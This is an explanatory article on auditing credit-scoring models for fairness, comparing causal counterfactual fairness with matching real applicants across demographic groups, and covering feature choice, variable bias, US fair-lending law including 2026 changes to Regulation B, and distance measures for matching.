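# Matching real applicants across demographic groups in place of a causal model in fairness audits

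## Counterfactual fairness and the causal model it needs

Many lenders use a statistical model to score credit applicants based on their income, debts, requested loan and other recorded facts. The lender approves applicants whose score clears a cutoff. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act forbid lenders to disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or ethnicity. Such a characteristic is called a protected attribute, written A from here on. A fairness audit checks whether a model treats people alike across the groups that A defines. The auditor may be a regulator, the lender's own staff or an outside researcher, and may know nothing about the model except its scores.

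Most audits compare groups, checking whether a lender approves men and women at the same rate or makes mistakes about them at the same rate. An individual applicant wants to know whether she would have received the same score if she had been a man. Group rates can't show this, because a model could lower the scores of half the women and raise the scores of the other half by the same amount without changing the women's average.

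Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the applicant's question into a definition. A decision is fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a model is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=\hat{y}\mid X=x, A=a)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=\hat{y}\mid X=x, A=a)$$

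for every possible output ŷ and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. X stands for everything else on the applicant's record, Ŷ for the model's output, and U for background factors that nobody recorded but that helped to make the record what it is. The subscript A←a′ means "set the attribute to a′ and let every consequence of that change run through".

The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides, which is easy to miss. Both sides concern one person, whose real attribute is a and whose real record is x. Kusner and colleagues stress that this is a different matter from comparing two people who happen to have the same record. (The probabilities are there because an auditor usually knows a person's background factors only roughly.)

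The difficulty is in working out every consequence of changing an applicant's group. Being a man instead of a woman may change someone's job, and through the job their income, and through income their debts. To work out by how much, an auditor needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations with one for each recorded variable. Each equation states how its variable depends on its causes and on background factors. The equations come with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each effect and no loops.

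With such a model in hand, the auditor can compute the person's structural counterfactual, the version of them with the other attribute and everything that follows from it. Kusner and colleagues take the recipe from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the person's background factors from their actual record.
2. Action: replace the equation for the protected attribute with the other value.
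3. Prediction: recompute every variable that depends on the attribute, keeping the background factors as inferred.

The auditor then feeds the recomputed record to the lender's model and looks at whether the score moves.

### A worked example

Suppose that this equation, with invented numbers, governs income in thousands of dollars:

$$\text{income} = 60 - 10A + U$$

Suppose income equals 60 − 10A + U, where A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and U covers everything else that affects a person's income and averages zero in both groups. A woman who earns 45 applies. The abduction step solves 45 = 60 − 10 + U, which gives her a U of −5. The action step sets A to 0 and keeps her U the same. The prediction step then computes 60 − 0 − 5 = 55, which is what she would have earned under this model if she had been a man.

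An auditor without the equation has two easier substitutes: change "woman" to "man" on the applicant's record and leave the rest alone, or find a real man who also earns 45. Suppose the lender's model does not use sex as an input and approves anyone who earns at least 50.

| Who goes through the model | A | Income | U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 1 | 45 | −5 | refuse |
| Her structural counterfactual | 0 | 55 | −5 | approve |
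| Her record with A flipped | 0 | 45 | not modelled | refuse |
| A matched man | 0 | 45 | −15 | refuse |

The lender's model is not counterfactually fair to her, because it refuses her but would approve her if she had been a man. Both substitutes miss this. The matched man has her income but not her background. His income is 45 without the penalty of 10, so his U must be −15. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that if the attribute affects X, no single person keeps the same X while the attribute varies, so holding X fixed means comparing different people who have the same X.

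Matching can also make the opposite error and show a gap when a score is counterfactually fair. Take a score equal to U itself, which a lender could compute as income − 60 + 10A. The woman and her structural counterfactual both score −5, so the score is counterfactually fair, but the matched man scores −15. Kusner and colleagues work through the same reversal with the equation X = A + U. A gap between two people with equal incomes is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach of their definition.

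### Why auditors rarely have the equations

The equation above has one cause and one effect, but a credit file has dozens of variables, and someone has to decide which affect which. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible causal graphs for ten variables at 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Common sense rules out most of these (income does not cause sex), and algorithms can search the rest for graphs that fit the data, but the search often leaves the direction of some arrows open. For example, if the data show only that A and C are unrelated once B is known, the graph could be A → B → C, the same chain with both arrows reversed, or one in which B causes both A and C. Valério and colleagues therefore run the audit over many plausible graphs instead of one.

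Undecided arrows in the causal graph can matter a good deal in lending. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, studied mortgage applications in New York State, where Black applicants were buying in census tracts with an average minority share of 57.7%, compared with 27.2% for white applicants. His main analysis treats the tract as a background fact that precedes an applicant's race in the graph, but the tract could also be partly an effect of race, through segregation. He concedes that treating it as an effect would shrink the share of the racial gap in denials that counts as direct discrimination and enlarge the share that operates through applicants' finances. Whether race and sex can be causes at all is also disputed, because nobody can assign them to a person the way a doctor assigns a drug. Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can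 be causes. They read "changing race" as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which are feasible, such as randomizing the names on job applications.

Hidden causes are another problem. Rajamanickam lists wage discrimination by employers, neighbourhood disinvestment, inherited wealth and school quality as unmeasured factors that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision.

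Selection can cause a similar problem, because an auditor sees only the people who applied. Suppose that men who apply earn 60 on average and women who apply earn 50. The equation in the example attributes the whole gap to sex. But sex itself may lower a woman's earnings by only 4, with the other 6 arising because women with favourable background factors apply less often. Then the woman who earns 45 has a U of −11, her structural counterfactual earns 49, and a cutoff of 50 rejects them both. The lender's model now passes the test in her case, although the data are the same. Loftus and colleagues use police stops to show that this is hard to detect. When the records cover only people whom officers chose to stop, a real link between race and drug possession can look identical to one created by the stopping itself.

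Even a correct graph and a complete set of variables would not settle the matter, because different equations can fit the same data equally well. Compare the original equation with this one:

$$\text{income} = 60 - 10A + (1-2A)\,U$$

Men still earn 60 + U, but women now earn 50 − U. If U is spread symmetrically around zero, the old and new equations produce the same distribution of incomes for each sex. Yet the woman earning 45 now has a U of 5, and her structural counterfactual earns 65 instead of 55. Income data could not distinguish the two equations, and neither could an experiment that assigned people's sex at random, even if one were possible. Taken literally, the new equation is implausible, because it implies that whatever raises a man's income lowers a woman's. But an equation in which only one factor, such as parenthood, works that way can also produce the same incomes with different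 counterfactuals, and it is much harder to dismiss.

Kusner and colleagues accept all this. They write that infinitely many structural equations are compatible with the same observable distribution, and that any model that survives testing remains a conjecture. They defend causal models because these make assumptions about how unfairness arises explicit, so critics can challenge them. That seems right, but it suits a designer who wants to build a fair model better than an auditor who has to accuse a lender of unfairness.

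They mention that a model needs very few assumptions if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, but they expect few such variables in most problems. Their own demonstration, on records of 21,790 American law students, had none, because they believed that race and sex had influenced the entrance test, the earlier grades and the first-year grades. So they posited an unobserved quantity called knowledge, fitted a causal model around it, and tested two ordinary grade predictors on the assumption that this model was true. For the predictor that used every feature, changing a student's race in the model changed the predicted grades. Changing sex did not, because the fitted weights for men and women were nearly equal (0.93 and 1.06 for earlier grades, 1.1 and 1.1 for the test). The result for sex therefore depends on a few fitted weights in a causal graph that they assumed.

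### How often anyone has tried it on credit data

Rajamanickam reports that a systematic review of 414 articles found no study applying counterfactual fairness to real credit data, which overstates the review's scope. He attributes the review to "Alves et al.", but his journal reference leads to *Towards Fair AI*, by de Castro Vieira, Barboza and colleagues (2025). Their database search returned 414 articles before screening, of which they read 50 closely and analysed 34. They report that none of the 34 "operationalizes Counterfactual Fairness" and attribute this to the difficulty of specifying a full causal graph for credit data. They searched four databases for peer-reviewed work in English up to 1 October 2024.

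The idea does appear in the literature, though it is missing from a small, filtered sample. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) includes an experiment on the Home Credit Default Risk data, a set of real loan records on the competition site Kaggle. Its causal model was made by hand, in what the paper calls a simulation of a domain expert's analysis. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) tests three credit-scoring models on 1,000 cases from a wholly synthetic causal model, for a scenario in which real data are unavailable and the evaluator can only query the lender's system. The structural counterfactuals in that test are correct by construction because the same equations generated the applicants, a guarantee that an auditor of a real lender doesn't have.

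### The mortgage records

Data on real lending decisions are plentiful. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most sizeable US mortgage lenders to report on each application they receive, and the resulting data are public. One purpose of the data, stated in the implementing rule (eCFR, *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)*), is to help identify possible discriminatory lending. The 2025 data come from 4,782 institutions, according to FFIEC (2026), the council of federal banking regulators that publishes them, and cover 13.5 million applications, according to NCRC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for fair lending.

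An HMDA record gives the loan amount, the loan's type and purpose, the applicant's income and race, and what the lender did with the application. It does not cover what happens afterwards, including whether the borrower repays. The recorded outcome, which audits call the label and write as y, is therefore the lender's decision. An auditor who reads y = 1 as "creditworthy" is relying on the judgment of a past underwriter who may have discriminated.

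The public files also lack the credit score, a serious gap for anyone who wants to find applicants with similar finances. In its final policy guidance (Federal Register, 2019), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed the score, the property's address and the application date among the fields it would withhold. Rajamanickam estimated the scores from interest rates where the lender made the loan and from the stated reasons for denial where it did not. He describes the resulting error as ordinary measurement noise, but because he used different rules for approved and refused applicants, the estimates depend on the lender's decision.

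His New York sample still shows how much two groups can differ. It covers 82,721 white and 6,744 Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans in 2022. Lenders refused 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants. The white applicants' income averaged $204,500 and their loans averaged 79.0% of the property's value, compared with $143,600 and 86.7% for the Black applicants.

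### Flipping the attribute

With data like these and no causal model, an auditor can change the race or sex in each record and run it through the lender's model again. This detects a model that uses the attribute directly. But if the attribute is not one of the model's inputs, the score cannot change, and the lender passes the test however the model uses postcodes.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, object to the records that flipping creates. Postcode correlates with race because of segregation, and some kinds of work correlate with sex. Changing only a Black applicant's race to white produces a white applicant with a Black applicant's typical neighbourhood, occupation and schooling. Each of those mismatches is common enough, but almost nobody may have all of them, and the lender's model has had few or no such people to learn from, so it has to extrapolate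 to score them. The flipped record also isn't the person's structural counterfactual. In the income example, it stays at 45 because the flip doesn't change anything else that being a man would have changed.

Popoola and Sheppard propose pairing each applicant with a matched counterpart, the real person from the other group whose finances are closest to the applicant's, and comparing the model's outputs for the two. The pairing requires no causal graph or equations, and they "do not claim causal counterfactual validity" for it. They test the method on datasets that include HMDA data from 2024.

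## Which applicants count as comparable

An auditor looking for a counterpart with similar finances first has to decide which facts about a person count as finances. A man may earn exactly what a female applicant earns and still differ from her in savings, occupation and postcode. He matches her perfectly if only income counts, but perhaps poorly if the other features count too. Popoola and Sheppard call the chosen features the financial feature set, F. The auditor ignores the rest of the record when choosing the counterpart, although the lender's model may still use it.

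They admit a feature to F if and only if it meets three criteria:

1. It reflects creditworthiness or the ability to repay.
2. Fair-lending regulation does not prohibit it.
3. It is not a strong proxy (a stand-in) for a protected attribute.

They leave the choice to lending experts and regulators' guidance. For credit decisions, they expect F to include income, credit score, length of credit history, debt-to-income ratio, length of employment and liquid assets. They expect it to exclude home address, school or college, and "certain occupation categories" in which one group predominates.

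### Eight features against the criteria

| Feature | Reflects ability to repay? | Legal to use? | Free of group membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | Yes, but a lender may not penalize income from public assistance | No, though few auditors would drop it |
| Credit score | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Yes | Yes | Partly, since income is half of it |
| Property value | Indirectly, through what the lender could recover | Yes | Doubtful, since it depends on the neighbourhood |
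| Postcode | Sometimes | Not as a way to avoid minority areas | No |
| Education | Sometimes | Yes | Disputed |
| Occupation | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on the occupation |
| Age | Sometimes | Under conditions | Age is itself a protected attribute |

Each of the eight features is open to dispute, mostly over whether it is a proxy. Popoola and Sheppard exclude postcodes because they correlate with race, but income does too. In the New York mortgage records, white applicants earned far more on average than Black applicants. Popoola and Sheppard don't specify how high a correlation must be to count as strong. An auditor could instead call a feature a proxy only if it predicts repayment mainly because it predicts the applicant's group. Income would then be acceptable, because it helps predict repayment among applicants of the same race. Postcode might be acceptable in one city but not in another.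 But this test requires repayment records, which HMDA data lack.

The dispute over credit scores shows how much the definition matters. In 2007 the Federal Reserve combined a national sample of credit records with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022), the Federal Reserve found that scores had a "differential effect" on groups but did not discriminate by effect, because the characteristics behind the scores were not proxies for race under its own definition. Kumar and colleagues think this definition has limitations, and they report that nobody had yet successfully challenged credit scores in court over their effect on minorities.

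Education is more contested. The online lender Upstart used data on applicants' education in its model, and in 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave it a letter promising not to take enforcement action. Several Democratic senators objected that using this data could discriminate against minorities. Education may well predict repayment, so their objection is entirely about the third criterion.

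Property value is a financial measure that also reflects location, because the same house is worth more in one neighbourhood than in another. An auditor who drops the postcode but keeps the property value is therefore still matching applicants partly on location.

The law makes age a difficult case. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act names age as a protected attribute, alongside race, sex and several others. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the latest revision of the detailed rules under the Act, lets a scoring system use age if the system is statistically sound and does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. No other protected attribute may be a variable in such a system.

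### The sets that Popoola and Sheppard used

Their own choices of F show how little the criteria restrict it. In German Credit, a benchmark of 1,000 loan records, they compare men with women, and F consists of credit amount, loan duration, instalment rate, present residence, age, number of existing credits and number of dependents.

Age is an odd choice for this list, given that the method is meant to help lenders comply with US law. Suppose that the women in the data are younger than the men and that a model gives young applicants lower scores. Women would then score lower on average, but comparing pairs matched on age would not reveal this gap, because both members of a pair are equally young. That might be the right result if age is a legitimate factor, but someone has to argue that it is. Matching on the number of dependents would be awkward in a mortgage audit, since the Fair Housing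 Act forbids discrimination against families with children.

The omissions from F are just as puzzling, because German Credit also records savings, credit history and length of employment, which are close to three of the features that Popoola and Sheppard call typical. The dataset stores these three as categories, and F consists of its seven numeric columns, so convenience may explain the choice better than the criteria do. Popoola and Sheppard also say elsewhere that length of employment carries a gender signal in this dataset, which is hard to reconcile with calling it typical.

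Adult Income, their second benchmark, holds 48,842 US census records. Its label is whether a person earns more than $50,000, so nobody in it is applying for credit. F contains capital gains, capital losses, weekly working hours and occupation. Popoola and Sheppard exclude education and marital status as potential proxies, but they keep occupation in a comparison of men with women, even though they objected to flipping the attribute partly because some employment sectors are gender-imbalanced. If a model marks down clerical workers, most of whom are women, matching clerks with clerks hides the effect on women.

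For the HMDA data, the matching uses loan amount, loan term, applicant income, property value, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. It leaves out census tract, county and ethnicity. This is the most defensible of the three sets of variables, but it lacks credit scores because the public files don't include them.

The synthetic data is the only case where the criteria indisputably hold. Its ten financial features are independent of group membership by construction, and the label depends only on those ten. Five more features serve as proxies, with averages half a standard deviation apart between the groups. Real financial data does not divide this cleanly into features independent of group membership and proxies for it.

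Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a different F may change the matches and the scores on their measure of whether a model's explanations agree within a pair. They call this "a degree of subjectivity" that practitioners must navigate. Their sensitivity tests vary the weights in the training objective but not F, so it is unknown how much the results depend on F.

### Omitted and included variables

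An auditor can wrongly omit a matching feature or wrongly include one, and these mistakes bias the result in opposite directions.

A lender receives applications from 100 men and 100 women who all earn $60,000. It ignores sex and approves anyone who has not missed a payment in two years, which is true of 80 of the men and 60 of the women. An auditor without payment records matches applicants on income alone and finds that the lender approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women. This gap of 20 percentage points makes the lender look unfair, although it applied the same sensible rule to everyone. If the auditor also matches on payment records, the gap disappears.

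Suppose a lender refuses everyone from the north side of a city and approves everyone from the south side, although people on both sides repay equally well. There are 100 Black applicants, of whom 80 live in the north, and 100 white applicants, of whom 20 live there. Their finances are identical. The lender approves 20 Black applicants and 80 white ones, so an auditor who matches on finances finds a gap of 60 percentage points. An auditor who adds the side of the city to F finds no gap, because the lender refuses both members of every northern pair and approves both members of every southern pair.

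In both examples the extra feature removes the gap, and the lender's decisions don't show whether it belonged in F. The cases differ because missed payments predict default and the side of the city does not.

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) discuss both mistakes in regressions, where an analyst "controls for" a feature instead of matching on it. The payment example shows omitted-variable bias, which they consider usual because analysts can rarely record everything that a decision-maker saw. The postcode example shows included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, which gets far less attention. They concede that a postcode could cause either error, because it tracks race but may also hold legitimate information about risk. Ayres suggested keeping such a feature in the regression but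 capping its weight at a justifiable level, which the analyst would then have to defend.

Their own remedy replaces the list of features with a single number:

1. Estimate each person's risk from everything on record, including the protected attribute and its proxies.
2. Compare how the decision-maker treated people from different groups who had the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how far an unrecorded factor could shift the result.

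In the two-sided city, everyone has the same chance of repaying, so this method compares northerners with southerners and finds the 60-point gap. If northerners defaulted more often, the method would allow for their higher estimated risk, because it counts a postcode only to the extent that it predicts repayment.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011, defining risk as the chance of carrying a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians of the same estimated risk. The disparities were substantially larger than those from an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded feature, so included-variable bias can matter considerably in practice. The same idea would work for matching, with estimated default risk in place of F, but even a lender observes repayment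 only for the people it approved.

Another way to avoid choosing features is the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1993. The analyst checks whether approved borrowers in each group repay equally often. If minority borrowers repay more often, the lender has apparently held them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how this test can fail. Suppose that white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the lender approves anyone above 90%. Approved Black borrowers repay more often, so the test indicates a double standard even though the lender applied the same cutoff to everyone.

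### Similarly situated applicants in law

Lawyers deal with the same problem when they ask whether two applicants were "similarly situated". The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA, August 2009), a manual shared by federal agencies that oversaw banks and credit unions, defines disparate treatment as treating an applicant differently because of a protected attribute. An examiner can prove it with overt evidence, such as a credit card limit of $750 for people aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for older people, or with comparative evidence, which is a difference in treatment that legitimate factors do not fully explain. Comparative evidence requires no proof of prejudice or conscious intent to discriminate.

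The manual gives an example of comparative evidence in which two couples apply for similar car loans and each has an adverse entry in their credit report. The lender discusses the report with the non-minority couple, learns that the entry is wrong and grants the loan. It refuses the minority couple without giving them a chance to discuss theirs.

Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral policy to everyone but the policy burdens one group more than others. The manual's example is a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000, which excludes more minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. The lender can defend the policy as a business necessity, but may still lose if another policy would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

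Approval rates alone seldom settle a disparate-impact case. Kumar and colleagues explain that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare the rates for *qualified* applicants, so analysts must again decide what belongs in F, and the answer depends on the doctrine. To test for disparate treatment, they usually control for every relevant risk factor except obvious proxies, because they want to know whether group membership made a difference beyond the lender's other criteria. To test for disparate impact, they have to leave out any criterion that is being challenged.

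Jung and colleagues illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in employment law. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out most Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with the job. Ayres points out that a regression controlling for the diploma would probably have shrunk the racial gap. The smaller gap would not have been a defence, because the plaintiffs were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

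This creates a problem for Popoola and Sheppard. They keep proxies out of F, which gives a comparison suited to disparate impact, but they describe the bias they are looking for as disparate treatment. In the two-sided city, pairs matched on finances show the 60-point gap, but they would be the same whatever the lender's reason for avoiding the north. If the reason is who lives there, the lender is redlining, which the agencies' manual classes as disparate treatment. If the lender sincerely but wrongly believes that northern houses are losing value, the case is one of disparate impact.

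### How examiners compare loan files

Bank examiners were comparing real applicants long before anyone proposed doing it for machine-learning models. Their agencies' manual sets out a comparative file review for home and consumer loans.

1. Examiners draw two samples, usually from the past twelve months: refused applicants from the protected group and approved applicants from the comparison group. If either group is too small, they need not attempt the review.
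2. They include every recorded exception to the lender's rules and choose the other files so as to find as many borderline cases as possible.
3. They discard applicants who were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified, since discrimination is more likely where a loan officer has room for judgment.
4. They enter the borderline cases in a spreadsheet. Income, loan amount and debt always go in, and so does a credit score if the lender uses or regularly records one. The remaining columns follow the lender's own criteria. A comments field records any help or waiver that the applicant received.
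5. For each reason for refusal, they rank the refused applicants, starting with the one who came closest to qualifying. This person is the benchmark.
6. They look for approved applicants from the comparison group who were no better qualified than the benchmark, and call each one an "overlap approval". They then check each overlap approval against the refused applicants further down the ranking.
7. They put the findings to the lender's management, and expand the sample if the evidence is suggestive but does not establish a pattern.

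Suppose a lender refused three Black applicants for having too much debt, with debt-to-income ratios of 41%, 44% and 48%, and approved two white applicants at 42% and 45%. The benchmark is the applicant at 41%. Both approvals overlap with that refusal, and the approval at 45% also overlaps with the refusal at 44%. The lender then has to explain the difference, and if its explanation is not credible, the agency may find that the lender discriminated.

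In a file review, examiners take most of the features they compare from the lender's written or stated policy, while Popoola and Sheppard want experts to decide what *should* count. A file review can therefore catch a lender that applies its own rules unevenly, but it will miss a bad rule that is applied evenly. The manual does not ask examiners to plan their examinations around disparate impact.

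Examiners also correct the features before comparing them, which automated matching does not do. In one of the manual's examples, a lender counts a comparison-group applicant's short-term overtime as income, which lowers his debt-to-income ratio to 42%, and approves him. It ignores a protected-group applicant's overtime and refuses him at 46%. Examiners following the manual would include the overtime and use a ratio of 41% for the refused applicant. The approved applicant then looks slightly less qualified than the refused one, and the lender has to explain why it treated them differently.

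An auditor who matched on the recorded ratios would commit the included-variable error because those ratios already reflect the lender's unequal treatment, even though almost everyone accepts them as a financial feature. HMDA data can have the same problem because they contain the ratio the lender relied on.

When a lender uses a credit-scoring system, the manual directs examiners mainly to overrides, the cases in which an employee departed from the score. An audit with matched counterparts examines the score itself, which examiners following the manual largely take for granted.

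### Regulation B since July 2026

For decades Regulation B recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". When Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022, the consensus was that plaintiffs could bring disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though the Supreme Court had never ruled on the question. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to end that recognition in Regulation B, and it adopted the change as proposed on 22 April 2026.

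The CFPB's new text lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as the lender does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The next sentence used to invoke the effects test. It now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in deciding whether a lender has broken the law. The official commentary allows challenges to neutral criteria only where they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics.

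The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. The Fair Housing Act forbids lenders and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court read that phrase as covering effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no comparable phrase. Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress wrote the Act. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB does not think such reports are enough to override the text. Two federal appeals courts had found that the Act allows disparate-impact claims and two had assumed it does, but the CFPB believes none of them analysed the wording properly.

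The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations had sued in May to overturn it, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it during the case. The briefing schedule runs until 12 January 2027, and an appeal is likely whoever wins. Lenders are subject to the new text unless a court sets the rule aside.

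Matched applicants still provide comparative evidence of disparate treatment when people use discretion, as when loan officers waive a debt limit for white applicants but enforce it against similar Black applicants. Matching is now less useful as evidence against a scoring model. A model that takes race or sex as an input violates the regulation on its face, and an auditor can establish that from the list of inputs alone. If the model has no such input, a gap within matched pairs must come from other features, such as the postcode or remaining differences in finances. Under the new commentary, the auditor would also have to show that somebody chose or applied those features in order to discriminate, which matched pairs cannot show. The commentary also states that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". That sentence will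 make it hard to argue, as Popoola and Sheppard do, that a model commits disparate treatment when its reasoning differs between groups.

There is no settled standard for how much statistical evidence a claim of disparate treatment needs. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone are not enough, but it declined, saying courts are better placed to judge.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. Matched pairs that show the effect of a postcode rule can support such a claim, subject to the lender's defence of business necessity. HMDA also requires mortgage lenders to record each applicant's race and sex, but Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about them for most other credit. An auditor of car loans or credit cards therefore usually has to estimate race before matching applicants. The CFPB has itself estimated race from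 surnames and addresses in enforcement cases. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm in the new rule that they may keep using such estimates to check their own compliance, but it declined.

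## How a matched counterpart is found

Once an auditor has settled on F, finding a counterpart is a search problem. Popoola and Sheppard search only among people who share the applicant's label, so a refused woman may get a refused man as her counterpart but never an approved one. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the records by label and group into four parts, such as approved women, refused women, approved men and refused men.
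2. Standardise every feature in F by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread.
3. Build a KD-tree, a kind of search index, for each part.
4. For each applicant, look up the nearest person in the part with the same label and the other group.
5. Return that person's full record.

An applicant stays unmatched if that part is empty, or if the nearest person in it lies beyond the distance threshold δ.

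In symbols, the counterpart of an applicant with record x, label y and attribute a is

$$\tilde{x}=x_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\underset{i:\;A_i=1-a,\;y_i=y}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\left\lVert x_F^{\text{std}}-(x_i)_F^{\text{std}}\right\rVert_2$$

The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each feature. "Argmin" picks the person i for whom this distance is smallest, and the conditions beneath it restrict the search to people in the other group with the same label. Dividing by the standard deviation affects the distance, but subtracting the average does not, because the average cancels out of every difference.

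The search uses only F, but the last step returns the counterpart's whole record, so the lender's model also scores him on his own postcode, job and schooling.

The KD-tree saves time. The New York mortgage sample has 82,721 white and 6,744 Black applicants, and comparing each Black applicant with every white applicant who has the same label takes more than 400 million distance calculations. To build a tree for the refused men, for example, a program splits them in half at their median income. It then splits each half at its median debt-to-income ratio and keeps cycling through the features until each group holds only a few men.

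To find a woman's counterpart, the program follows the splits down to the compartment where she would belong and measures her distance to the men there. Suppose the nearest is 0.4 away. The program then works back up the tree. At each split, it skips the other branch unless she is within 0.4 of the dividing value, because otherwise no man there can be nearer. This search finds the same man as comparing her with every man would.

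Popoola and Sheppard give the time for one search as |F| log n, where |F| is the number of features and n the number of records, so doubling the records adds about one more split. This is realistic when there are few features. With dozens, even the nearest man is usually far away, so the program can rule out few branches and the tree is hardly faster than checking everyone.

### A worked example

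A lender refuses a woman who earns $60,000, has a debt-to-income ratio of 36% and wants to borrow 80% of a property's value. It also refuses Adam, Ben and Carl. Suppose the standard deviation is $20,000 for income and 10 percentage points for each of the two ratios.

| | Income | Debt-to-income | Loan-to-value | Distance in raw units | Distance after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | $60,000 | 36% | 80% | | |
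| Adam | $61,000 | 50% | 95% | 1,000 | 2.05 |
| Ben | $70,000 | 41% | 85% | 10,000 | 0.87 |
| Carl | $80,000 | 36% | 80% | 20,000 | 1.00 |

In raw units, Adam is the closest match by a wide margin. His debt-to-income ratio is 14 points higher than the applicant's, but the calculation gives this no more weight than a $14 difference in income. If the auditor enters incomes in thousands of dollars instead, Ben is closest, with a distance of 12.2, against 20.0 for Carl and 20.5 for Adam. The choice of unit shouldn't decide who counts as comparable, and dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation removes the unit. Ben is half a standard deviation from the applicant on each feature, so his distance is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.87.

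However, standardising has the unintended effect of giving more weight to features that vary little across the population, as *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* notes of the same kind of scaling. Loan term, which is in the F that Popoola and Sheppard use for HMDA data, could easily be such a feature. If 95% of loans run for 30 years and the other 5% for 15 years, the standard deviation is about 3.3 years, so the two terms are 4.6 standard deviations apart. An applicant for a 15-year loan would then get a counterpart with a 15-year loan even if his income differed from hers by $80,000.

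### Other ways to measure closeness

Gower distance is the plain average of the differences between two people across all features. In Alvarez and Ruggieri's *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), the difference for a number such as income is the gap between the two people divided by the range from the lowest to the highest value in the data. The difference for a category such as occupation is 0 if they share it and 1 if they don't. Euclidean distance squares each difference, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones.

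If each range in the example is five standard deviations wide, Carl becomes the closest match, with a distance of 0.07, against 0.10 for Ben and 0.20 for Adam. Carl differs from the applicant only in income, while Ben differs a little in everything. The two formulas therefore produce different rankings of one $20,000 gap against three smaller gaps, and neither reflects how lenders weigh them.

Gower distance can handle categories, whereas Euclidean distance requires numbers. If an auditor codes clerks as 1, farmers as 2 and managers as 3, Euclidean distance places a clerk nearer to a farmer than to a manager only because of the coding. However, Gower distance counts a mismatch in occupation as much as the income gap between the poorest and the richest applicant. It also divides each difference in income by the full range of incomes, so a single applicant who earns $5 million can stretch the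 range so far that ordinary differences almost vanish.

Both distances can count the same fact twice. For HMDA data, F contains loan amount, property value and loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan amount divided by the property value. Mahalanobis distance corrects for such correlations. The methods guide *So Many Choices* (2025) lists it and the propensity score as frequent choices for matching. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) counts the need to define a distance as a drawback of comparing individuals, but also describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns a weighted distance from the data.

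A propensity score reduces a person's features to one number, the probability that someone with those features belongs to the protected group. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, estimate it with logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Two people with the same score can have quite different finances, such as a high income with heavy debts and a low income with light debts. Matching on the score makes the two groups similar on average, which suits a question about the lender's average behaviour better than a question about one applicant. Schwab, Linhardt and Karlen (2018), in *Perfect Match*, recommend matching on the score when the data has many features and on the features themselves when it has few. The datasets that Popoola and Sheppard use have at most ten features, so by that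 advice a distance on F is the better choice.

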